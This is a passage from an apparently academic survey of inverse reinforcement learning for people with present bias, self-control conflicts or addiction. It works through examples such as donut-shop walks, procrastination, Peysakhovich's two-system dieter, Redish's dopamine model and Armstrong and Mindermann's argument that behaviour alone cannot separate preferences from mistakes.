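This leaves five unknowns: the rewards, the beliefs, the type of person (not discounting at all, naive or sophisticated), the impatience k and the rationality parameter α. Evans and colleagues give each a uniform prior over a limited range. For every combination on a grid, a computer works out how probable the observed actions would be. The result is a joint distribution, which shows which explanations go together, such as "likes noodles" with "thought the noodle shop was open". Evans and colleagues wrote the person's decision-making as a short program in a language that carries out the inference automatically, so a researcher can add another bias by editing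 the program. (An alternative to hyperbolic discounting gives the person two decision systems.)

### Two walks past a donut shop

Alice and Beth are each looking for lunch on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, while D2 is on the shortest route to the cafe. Alice sets off along that route and ends up in D2. Beth takes a longer route and reaches the cafe.

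A consistent planner who knew the area would not have taken Alice's route. She would have gone to D1 for a donut or kept walking to the cafe. Temptation explains the route if donuts are pleasant immediately and the cafe's benefits come later.

To see how, suppose that a donut is worth 8 on arrival and −4 one step later, while the cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 10 one step later. D1 is four steps from the start, D2 is five, and the cafe is seven by the short route or nine by the detour. With k = 1, the discounted values are:

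| Option | From the start | One step from D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 0.93 | |
| Donut at D2 | 0.76 | 2.67 |
| Cafe by the short route | 1.36 | 2.50 |
| Cafe by the detour | 1.11 | |

Alice is naive. At the start, the cafe by the short route looks best to her, and she doesn't foresee that the donut will look better once she is outside D2. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would end up at D2 if she took the short route, and D2 is worth only 0.76 to her now, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to D1.

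Alice's lapse narrows down how much she values the cafe. With the other numbers fixed, she follows this path only if the cafe's later benefit is between about 6.2 and 10.8. If it were lower, she would have gone to D1 from the start, and if it were higher, she would have walked past D2. Evans and colleagues' model similarly implies that either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the cafe more than donuts, but not enough to resist them.

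Beth's walk becomes more ambiguous once the researcher allows for false beliefs. If the noodle shop was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing this, and then settled for the cafe. Under the model, both this explanation and temptation remain possible. If Beth strongly believed that the shop was open, her walk is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot, but without that belief it is no evidence of how much she likes them.

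### Two donuts and one vegetarian lunch

In one set of three episodes, a person ends up at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. The model that includes time inconsistency still gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that the person prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the cafe as noise.

On the trip to the cafe, the person took Beth's detour. Someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to walk further to avoid a donut shop, so this trip is stronger evidence than the two lapses. The probability that the person prefers the cafe rises above 0.59 if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely. It is still not far above a half, so the result is better evidence that counting choices can mislead than that this person prefers the cafe.

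An assistant could use such an inference to help. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, imagine a person in almost the same grid who wants to eat healthily and asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. A car that plans the shortest route passes the donut shop, where the passenger takes over and stops. A car that models the passenger's discounting proposes a detour before that point, which adds two steps. The passenger accepts the detour if saving two steps isn't worth the effort of taking control. In simulations, an AI with a model of the person could infer their biases and nudge them towards better decisions. This passenger asked for the help, but a donut chain could use the same model to choose a route past its shop.

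### Agreement with human judges

Evans and colleagues could not check their model's inferences against the true preferences of invented people, so in three experiments they compared the inferences with the judgements of human subjects.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and had already seen two episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. Of the four explanations they rated, giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. Wanting variety, liking long walks and simply preferring donuts all scored lower.

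The second experiment removed the background information and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The model's three leading explanations matched the subjects' in each case. Temptation was no longer the favourite and ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. In the model, this is because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of rewards, whereas a false belief produces them much more easily.

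In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches, and 54% concluded that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but 54% is the share of subjects who reached that conclusion, while 59% is the probability the model gives it. Even the reported margin of error, 7 percentage points, includes an even split. (If each subject gave one answer, a 95% margin should be nearer 14.) Still, the experiment suggests that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what that person likes best.

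Agreement with human judges is weaker evidence than recovering a preference known to be true. The judges and the researchers who wrote the model may share a folk theory of temptation, and that theory could be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

One better standard is a simulated person whose hidden settings the researcher chose. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who differed in how readily they noticed traffic cones, ice and parked cars, then tried to recover those biases from the driving. They did best with cones, where a collision carries only a small penalty, and worse with parked cars, where the bias is more consequential. A driver who plans at all has such a strong reason to notice parked cars that the bias rarely affects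 the route. The researchers already knew the drivers' rewards, so they tested only whether they could infer biases, not preferences.

### Nine days of delay

In Steinhardt and Evans's procrastination example from earlier, six days of delay lead to a wrong inference under a standard model but not under one that allows for hyperbolic discounting, because the two models explain waiting differently. The procrastinator, also called Alice, has nine days to do a tedious task. Working lowers her utility by 1 that day and brings a reward R later, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The researcher has to infer R.

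A perfectly rational person would work on the first day or never, because waiting only adds to the penalty. Under the softmax rule, someone for whom the task is worth doing would work each day with a probability of at least one half. The chance of their waiting six days in a row is therefore at most 1 in 64, whereas someone who didn't care about the task could easily wait that long. Under the standard model, six days of waiting are thus strong evidence that R is less than the cost of the work.

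Alice does the task on the last day, which a person who didn't care about it would be unlikely to do, so the standard model then attributes her behavior to a very high level of noise. If she decides each day by something like a coin toss, her choices provide no information about R.

The other model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting but doesn't assume it, does better, as a small calculation shows. Suppose Alice is naive, with k = 1, that R is 2.4 and arrives the day after she works, and that the penalty is small enough to ignore. Working today is worth −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. Working tomorrow looks better, at −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so she waits. She makes the same calculation every morning until the last day, when she would get nothing by waiting, so she works. Any R between 2 and 3 gives this pattern. So Alice may care about the task even if she delays for a long time, and working at the last minute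 is good evidence that she does.

This inference relies on the task being equally tedious every day. If the tedium varies, a perfectly consistent person may also wait, hoping for an easier day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study this possibility for people who are either sophisticated or fully naive. Suppose a researcher knows the exact probability that someone who hasn't yet finished will do so on each day, and suppose this probability never falls as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that any degree of present bias, including none, can then produce the pattern under some distribution of the task's daily burdens and benefits.

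A researcher can estimate β by assuming a particular payoff distribution, but the assumption largely determines the estimate. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a consistent person (β = 1) has five days to complete a task. The researcher knows the average payoff, its variance and the long-run discount factor, but assumes the wrong shape for the distribution. The estimates of β range from 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the shape assumed. The logistic distribution, which corresponds to the softmax rule, gives about 0.76. The estimates stay well below 1 even with 30 or 60 days of data.

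The researcher can learn more by also asking the person each day how much they would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. The answers make the bias partly identifiable. In the same example, five days of answers reveal almost nothing, but 20 days are enough to estimate β closely if the researcher already knows the long-run discount factor.

### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans also warn that a model can predict what people do and still be wrong about what they value. For example, someone might spend 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model in which the person is working toward the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it represents the goal might bring its accuracy below 99%. A researcher who chose between the two models by accuracy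 would then pick the wrong one.

One objection is that this depends on an artificial example. Someone working towards a goal does the boring work differently from someone who enjoys it, so a model that understood the goal should make better detailed predictions. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but point out that a more accurate account of the mechanism doesn't always predict better. Linguists had good grounds to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words were better at predicting the next word. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely connected to the reward.

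The available data can make the problem worse. Online services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, and when they follow one person for years, they miss most of what happens offline. A log may show a student reading course notes every evening but leave out the exam and the internship that made the reading worthwhile, so the student seems to read course notes for fun.

Recent work on human behaviour still relies heavily on prediction. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that people plan indefinitely far ahead with a situation-dependent mixture of planners who look different distances ahead. They fitted the model to 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a driving game. On episodes held back for testing, it predicted 65% of actions in the first game and 72%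 in the second, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. Its estimates of how far ahead people looked also correlated with their self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

These gains are substantial, and the correlations suggest that the model captures something real about people. But nobody knows the players' true rewards. Kim and colleagues report that the reward their method inferred was consistent with the standard method's. In this case, a better account of how people plan improved the predictions without much changing the conclusion about what they wanted.

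### What unlimited data can identify

Alice's and Beth's walks involve only a few actions, which leaves open whether more data would resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate ask what a researcher could learn about someone with non-exponential discounting from a complete description of their behaviour. They distinguish resolute people, who stick to the plan that looked best at the start, from naive people, who behave like Alice, and sophisticated people, who behave like Beth. In the gym example from earlier, a resolute person joins and exercises, a naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated person never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would behave identically.

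Skalse and Abate then add softmax noise and work out which reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Softmax choices reveal only the differences between the actions available in a given state. A researcher can therefore add the same amount to every action in that state, and cancel the effect on earlier choices by adjusting the rewards for getting there. In the gym example, these two reward functions are indistinguishable:

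| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the gym | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |

With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, joining and then exercising is initially worth 1 to each person. Once they have joined, exercising is worth 1 less to each than going home. They therefore behave identically, whether both are naive or both are sophisticated. Without discounting, however, joining and then exercising is worth 13 to the first person and −2 to the second, who likes signing up but hates being a member. A helpful adviser would encourage the first to exercise and the second to avoid gyms.

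The same trick works for exponential discounters, but there it is harmless as long as the adviser uses the person's own discount factor, because both reward functions then recommend the same plan. A hyperbolic discounter has no consistent plan of their own for the adviser to adopt. The adviser has to apply some other discounting, and the ambiguity then affects the advice. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for any true reward function, unless the adviser's discounting between now and the next step happens to match the person's. The result holds even if the researcher already knows exactly how the person discounts. (A more general impossibility theorem covers cases where the researcher doesn't know what biases the person has.)

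The theorem allows any reward function, including the second person's. Evans and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by attaching the rewards they infer to a few restaurants. Such restrictions are often sensible, but they come from the researcher rather than the data. A researcher who knew that joining a gym is a small cost for everyone could rule out the second person's reward function.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that most models of behaviour are also not robust to a wrong discount parameter. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This challenges the more encouraging result by Hong and colleagues, which put a limit on how far a small error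 in the model can distort the reward. Hong and colleagues measured the numerical distance between reward functions, while Skalse and Abate used a measure based on how rewards rank plans. The choice of measure matters because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all plans in opposite orders.

Economists have looked for extra information that would narrow the possibilities. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. It uses exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that rule out certain direct effects on rewards. With these, the data usually determine both discount factors in principle, but researchers would struggle to estimate them precisely because the restrictions don't capture preference reversals well. Researchers could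 also observe the same person in different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transitions can identify a rational agent's rewards up to a constant. The survey describes rationality as the assumption shared by economists' models and IRL.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) also prove guarantees for learning from people whose mistakes fade with experience, such as a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. If the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, a system can learn which choice is best for them by copying their latest one. It can also learn how much they value the alternatives, but in general only under stronger assumptions about how the viewer learns. Someone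 who buys a donut every lunchtime for twenty years, and regrets it every afternoon, doesn't satisfy any of these assumptions, and a system that copied their latest choice would keep recommending donuts.

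## Inferring preferences from a person with two decision systems

Hyperbolic discounting explains temptation by giving a person one set of tastes and an unusual way of weighing delay. Another approach gives the person two sets of tastes. Psychologists often divide decision-making into system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and deliberate. Peysakhovich turns this division into a model for IRL. System 1 suggests an action, and system 2 can override the suggestion at a cost. Someone on a diet may therefore eat a donut because refusing it takes too much effort, even though they would rather not eat it. (Peysakhovich writes of the systems' desires and conflicts, but only as shorthand.)

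### The cost of self-control

Each system has its own reward function and its own discount factor. If a* is the best action by system 1's rewards, then taking another action a has a control cost:

Control cost = ψ × [r₁(a*) − r₁(a)]

The number ψ (psi) measures how hard self-control is. The person chooses the action for which system 2's reward, minus the control cost, is highest. In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie:

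| | Donut | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| System 1's reward | 1 | 0 |
| System 2's reward | −1 | 1 |

The donut takes no self-control, so it is worth −1 overall. The kale is worth 1 − ψ. The dieter therefore chooses kale if ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose the dieter orders a snack that will arrive k steps from now and can't change the order later. System 1's rewards shrink by γ₁ᵏ and system 2's by γ₂ᵏ, so the dieter orders kale if

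γ₂ᵏ − ψγ₁ᵏ ≥ −γ₂ᵏ, which means ψ ≤ 2 × (γ₂/γ₁)ᵏ

System 1 is the more impatient of the two, so this threshold rises with the delay. Peysakhovich's experiments use γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5, which gives:

| Snack arrives | Highest ψ at which the dieter picks kale | Choice when ψ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | Donut |
| In one step | 3.3 | Donut |
| In two steps | 5.4 | Kale |
| In three steps | 9.0 | Kale |

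The dieter eats a donut today but commits to eating kale two time steps from now. Each system discounts exponentially, and neither would change its ranking on its own. Together they reverse the dieter's choice because the donut's appeal falls faster with delay than the appeal of the diet goal does.

This model and present bias make different predictions about people who successfully resist temptation. Suppose ψ is 1. With both snacks available, kale is worth 0 and the donut −1, so the dieter picks kale. Without the donut, kale would be worth 1, because eating it would no longer take self-control. The dieter would therefore give up to 1 unit of reward to remove a donut they were never going to eat. A present-biased person who was sure of resisting would gain nothing by removing it. Seeing people give up reward in this way would be evidence that self-control itself reduces reward. That idea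 is also central to an earlier economic theory by Gul and Pesendorfer, which Peysakhovich's model includes as a special case.

### A detour around the donut

Peysakhovich next places the dieter on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, where reaching either one ends the walk. The control cost of a step now depends on what system 1 predicts will happen afterwards, and the model has two versions. A naive system 1 predicts that the person will follow its suggestions from the next step onwards. A sophisticated system 1 predicts what the person will actually do. These labels describe only system 1's predictions, unlike the earlier distinction between naive and sophisticated people.

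With a naive system 1, every step away from the donut takes self-control, even if the person was never going to reach it. At Peysakhovich's settings, the penalty for such a step is 1.92 when the donut is two moves away, but only 0.25 when it is six moves away. The person therefore keeps well away from the donut on the way to the kale. With a sophisticated system 1, a step away carries no extra penalty if the person would have walked past the donut anyway, so they pass much closer to it. In both versions the person takes a longer path than necessary, as Beth did to avoid the donut shop, but eats the donut if they start close to it.

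The naive version is equivalent to a rational agent whose reward is system 2's reward minus the control cost of each step. A rational model can therefore reproduce this behaviour too, but its reward mixes what the person values with the effort of resisting. The sophisticated version maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two systems. The two totals use different discount factors, so this person has no single standard value function.

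### What rational IRL infers

To test whether IRL could recover the dieter's preferences, Peysakhovich generated walks from both versions of the model, sampling 50 trajectories from starting points across the grid. The choices were only slightly noisy, with a rationality parameter of 100. Peysakhovich then fitted three models to each dataset by maximum likelihood, supplied all of them with the true discount rates, and repeated the experiment 16 times:

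| Model used for inference | Walks with a naive system 1 | Walks with a sophisticated system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrong: the person likes donuts | Wrong: the person likes donuts |
| Naive two-system | Correct | Wrong |
| Sophisticated two-system | Correct order of preferences | Correct |

The rational model goes wrong because of the walks that start near the donut. Someone who disliked donuts and had no trouble resisting them could walk away, so the model can explain eating one only by assigning donuts a positive reward. The correct two-system models infer that donuts have a positive reward for system 1 and a negative one for system 2.

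An assistant using the rational model would bring this person a donut rather than nothing. By system 2's rewards, eating it makes the person worse off by 1. But with ψ = 5, refusing it would carry a self-control penalty of 5, so they eat it. The assistant records another donut eaten and becomes more confident that the person likes donuts. A media platform could make the same mistake about its users, whom other researchers have also modelled as having two systems.

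A two-system model doesn't always avoid the problem, since the naive version fails on data from the sophisticated one. Peysakhovich considers it an open question which version describes people better, but finds the naive one more plausible. In this experiment, though, the sophisticated model was the safer choice, because it ranked the snacks correctly in both datasets. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one small grid. The simulated people also behaved exactly as one of the models assumed, so we can learn little from it about how well the method would work on real people.

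Fitting methods that improved the estimate in small steps got stuck on poor answers, so Peysakhovich used a slower search over many candidates at once, which required solving a planning problem for each candidate. Solving these problems is manageable for two snacks on a grid but would be much harder for a large catalogue of videos.

The method also requires observing the person's choices both when the temptation is immediate and when it is delayed. If the donut is always within reach, choices depend only on the sum r₂ + ψr₁, which is 4 for the donut and 1 for kale, so a rational person with rewards of 4 and 1 would behave identically. The same ambiguity arises with the smoker at the coffee break. An order for later delivery provides the missing information, because the donut's overall advantage is 3 if the snack arrives now but −0.16 if it arrives in two steps. A researcher who knows both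 discount factors and how noisy the choices are can work out from these two numbers that system 2 favours kale by 2.

Researchers don't usually know the discount factors, so they would need choices at more delays to estimate them. Even then, the data would show only that one influence on the person fades quickly and another slowly. Peysakhovich's model assigns the slower-fading one to system 2, but treating it as what the person really wants is a further assumption.

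### A learning signal that never fades

Peysakhovich's reward functions stay fixed, although in reality both systems learn. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposes that addictive drugs corrupt the learning process itself. The theory builds on temporal-difference learning, a method in which a learner keeps an estimate V of how good a situation is and corrects it after each experience. Leaving out discounting, the correction uses a prediction error, δ:

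δ = reward + value of the next situation − V

New V = V + η × δ

Here η is the learning rate. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. If it unexpectedly delivers two sodas, δ is positive and you become more willing to use it. Once it reliably delivers the one soda you paid for, δ is zero and you stop learning, though you still enjoy the drink. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine carry this error signal.

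Since cocaine raises dopamine even when nothing surprising has happened, Redish adds a drug effect D to the error and doesn't let the error fall below it:

δ = the larger of (reward + value of the next situation − V + D) and D

Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 for the drug and a D of 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and nothing of value follows the drug. Once V has reached the true reward of 1, each further dose adds 0.0025, so V reaches 2 after 400 more doses and 3 after 800, even though the drug is no more rewarding than before. V keeps rising because of the floor on δ. Without it, V would settle at 1.025, a small and harmless overestimate.

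In the simulations, the learner chose the drug more often as it gained experience, and higher costs reduced its drug use less than they reduced its pursuit of natural rewards. It could still choose an alternative reward over the drug if that reward was large enough. Redish suggests this may be why treatments that pay people in vouchers to abstain have some success, and predicts that these treatments should work best early in an addiction.

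Becker and Murphy's addict takes a drug because it is worth its full price, whereas Redish's takes it because of a false estimate of its value. Redish calls such addiction inherently irrational. An IRL method that assumes accurate planning would treat the inflated estimate as the reward, and infer a reward of about 3 after those 800 doses. Adding the number of past doses to the state would let the model fit the growth in use, but the inferred reward would then rise with the number of past doses, which is close to Becker and Murphy's account of craving.

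Experiments have given the theory mixed support. Redish predicted that an experienced user would have one dopamine surge on seeing a cue for the drug and another on taking it. Researchers later found both surges in rats, though in different parts of the brain region they studied. There is less support for the prediction that every dose increases the drug's value. Redish describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's theory predicts that the remaining lever would gain value, but the results did not fit that prediction.

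The theory also makes a prediction about blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If a drug always produces a learning signal, it should make the animal learn about the tone as well. The first test, with cocaine, found ordinary blocking. In a later experiment with nicotine, most rats also showed blocking, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food. The theory may therefore fit the minority of animals that become addicted better than it fits drug users in general. Redish had already called it highly unlikely that values rise without limit, and showed that a version in which dopamine gradually loses its effect behaves similarly with finite values.

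Other evidence suggests that assigning each drug a single value is too simple. Many experiments have found that rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin. Yet Serge Ahmed's laboratory found that when the same rats could choose directly between the two, they reliably took saccharin. Redish suggests that the first test measures a reward's value in a habit system and the second measures its value in a planning system. A researcher who used revealed preference would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

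In *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, Keramati and Gutkin (2013) combine Redish's idea with several levels of decision-making, from abstract plans down to detailed movements. Each level learns partly from the one above, and the drug adds a fixed amount to the value at each level. In their simulation, when a punishment follows the drug, the drug's value becomes negative at the top level but stays positive at the bottom. With practice, the lower levels take control, so the simulated addict keeps taking the drug despite its negative value at the planning level. This model reproduces blocking, and the values stay finite.

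Redish's 2004 model doesn't easily explain addictions that don't involve drugs because, as the gambling research review *Disordered gambling* notes, it seems to imply that only drugs can create an addicted state. Redish and colleagues later proposed a different mechanism for gambling, in which a win makes players value the game more, but a loss makes them decide that the situation was different. In other models, competition between habit and planning produces compulsive use without drugs. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) use this approach to simulate social media users in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*.

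### Which system's preferences count?

Peysakhovich measures well-being by system 2's rewards, and presents this as an advantage over hyperbolic discounting. An adviser to a hyperbolic discounter has to choose which moment's ranking to use, whereas in the two-system model, system 2's ranking is always available. But the adviser still has to assume that system 2's ranking is the one that matters, and Peysakhovich says that the advantage depends on this assumption.

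There are some good arguments for the assumption. System 1 may learn from a few donuts that they are delicious without connecting them with a failed diet months later, whereas system 2 can take both facts into account. If Redish or Keramati and Gutkin are right about drugs, the habitual valuation is also partly a chemical artefact. People with addictions also often side with system 2, saying they want to quit and paying for help.

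Still, the pleasure of eating a donut is real, and an adviser might want to give it some weight. If system 1's rewards count as much as system 2's, the donut is worth −1 + 1 = 0 and kale is worth 1, so the advice is still to eat kale. However, the dieter's choices reveal only the product of ψ and system 1's reward. A person with ψ = 5 who gets 1 unit of pleasure from a donut behaves exactly like a person with ψ = 1 who gets 5 units. For the second person, the donut is worth −1 + 5 = 4, so the advice is to eat the donut. An adviser who ignores system 1 can give both people the same advice, but one who counts its rewards has to know whether a person has weak self-control or really loves donuts, which can't be inferred from these choices.

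Deliberate wishes can also be wrong. Redish gives the example of a teenager who starts smoking because he mistakenly believes it will make him look cool and attract girls. The error is in his planning, and a reflexive dislike of smoke would have served him better. He wants to be attractive, so the model could handle this case by separating his beliefs from his rewards, as Evans and colleagues do. It has more difficulty with wishes imposed by other people. Suppose a girl whose classmates mock her weight resolves to skip lunch, although she is already underweight. Eating lunch has a reward of 1 for system 1 and −1 for system 2, the same as the dieter's donut, and skipping it has rewards of 0 and 1, the same as kale. An assistant that respected system 2 would help her starve. The model doesn't distinguish her from the dieter, so the assistant needs information about where her wish came from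 or what will happen if she acts on it.

Even without outside pressure, system 2 may not have a consistent set of preferences to discover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned without error. In their view, this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Identifying that agent with system 2 doesn't help, because system 2 evolved later, apparently to support system 1 with difficult problems, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to make coherent decisions by itself.

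An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen creates a problem for Peysakhovich's model in particular. They asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. If one step in the model is a day, system 1 should have had little influence on this choice, because at Peysakhovich's settings its weight relative to system 2 falls from 5 to 0.15 over seven days. Yet workers chose unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even if the delivery time was the same. So choosing in advance doesn't reliably reveal what a person would want in a calm moment. If a recommender asked its users to set limits for next week, their answers might also depend on their state when asked.

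Hausman (2016) replies to this critique in *On the Econ within*. He considers Joe, who sometimes buys cake in a cafeteria but generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. In Hausman's view, these facts are enough to conclude that Joe prefers fruit, without supposing that he has a perfectly rational agent inside him. One could also avoid the inner agent by defining Joe's corrected preference as the one he would have after the smallest change that made his attitudes consistent. But this may not settle which food he prefers, because giving up cake and caring a little less about his waistline might be equally small changes.

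*'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues' response to Hausman, adds some details about Joe. He also values small pleasures and thinks that people can stick too rigidly to resolutions. When he sees the cake in the cafeteria, he decides that this is a time to be spontaneous. He regrets it when he is in front of the mirror. But if he had left his money at home and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which is his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when someone asks.

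This is a strong objection to treating every lapse from a diet as a mistake, but it is weaker for addiction. Infante and colleagues accept that a two-system model may be a reasonable description of drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. If a smoker says they want to stop, both just after a cigarette and while craving one, knows the health risks, and has paid for help several times, an assistant has good reason to act on that wish. Most of that reason, though, comes from what the smoker says and does away from cigarettes. In Joe's case, an assistant would hide the cake if it learned his preferences at the mirror, but leave it at the front of the counter if it learned them in the cafeteria.

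## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Present bias, cue-triggered lapses and costly self-control are different theories of how people go wrong, and a researcher can infer a different preference from the same smoking record under each one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to choose between such theories by inferring a person's mistakes and preferences together, even for a researcher who favours simple explanations.

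### One smoker, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Behaviour is what comes out when the planner is applied to the reward:

p(R) = policy

A planner, such as a perfect maximiser or a naive hyperbolic discounter, turns a reward into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the researcher already knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so more observation would add nothing. The only remaining task is to pick the right pair of planner and reward from all those that produce this policy.

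Suppose a smoker has a cigarette at every coffee break. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for smoking, compared with abstaining | What would help the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | A supply of cigarettes |
| Perfect minimiser, who always picks the worst option | −1 | Taking the cigarettes away |
| Indifferent agent, who smokes whatever the reward is | Any number at all | Depends on the number |
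| Present-biased person (β = 0.4) | 4.2 now and −5 later | Support in quitting |

The present-biased person is the smoker from the earlier comparison who feels the later harm as only 2 when deciding. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three "degenerate". The minimiser and the indifferent agent are absurd descriptions of a person, but they predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly.

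More varied data doesn't rule out any of these three explanations. If the smoker also pays to enter a locked clinic, they could be a maximiser who wants to be there, a minimiser who wants to stay away, or an indifferent agent who goes by reflex. The payment is evidence that the smoker wants to quit only if we already assume that people tend to pay for things they want.

For any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be.

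An assistant that doesn't know whether a smoker loves or hates smoking risks doing the maximum harm whether it hands out cigarettes or confiscates them. Tossing a coin to decide limits the expected loss to half of the maximum. Everitt and colleagues had already proved that no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

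Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the smoker would do, in any situation, has a million lines. Adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward turns any fitting pair into such a program, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than a million lines. But a few extra lines also turn the million-line program into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of zero and a planner that ignores the reward and runs the program. The correct pair can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than the degenerate ones.

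Suppose we take the correct pair of planner and reward, reverse the sign of the reward, and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The new pair produces the same behaviour and its description is barely longer, so we can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite by favouring simpler pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This part of the case is informal, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because we couldn't identify the correct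 pair by its simplicity even if it were only as long as the degenerate ones.

One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take only a short program. This restriction seems fair, because building the right answer into the language would add a hidden assumption.

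### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

The shortest program for the smoker's behaviour may well work by planning towards goals. If so, the degenerate pair also contains those goals, hidden inside the planner. This suggests studying how a person decides as well as what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. If she judges her chances from the cards, she expects to win and calls because she wants the money. If she judges them from Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose and calls because she wants him to win. An observer can't tell from the call alone which she wants. They could tell by reading her algorithm if they knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, but nobody has labelled the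 corresponding parts of a human brain.

The alternative is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must already share many of these assumptions. For example, they might assume that a person who keeps saying they want to quit smoking usually means it. That would rule out the explanation that the person loves smoking and is rationally maximising their reward. But no record of behaviour could establish the assumption, because talking is also behaviour and has to be interpreted too.

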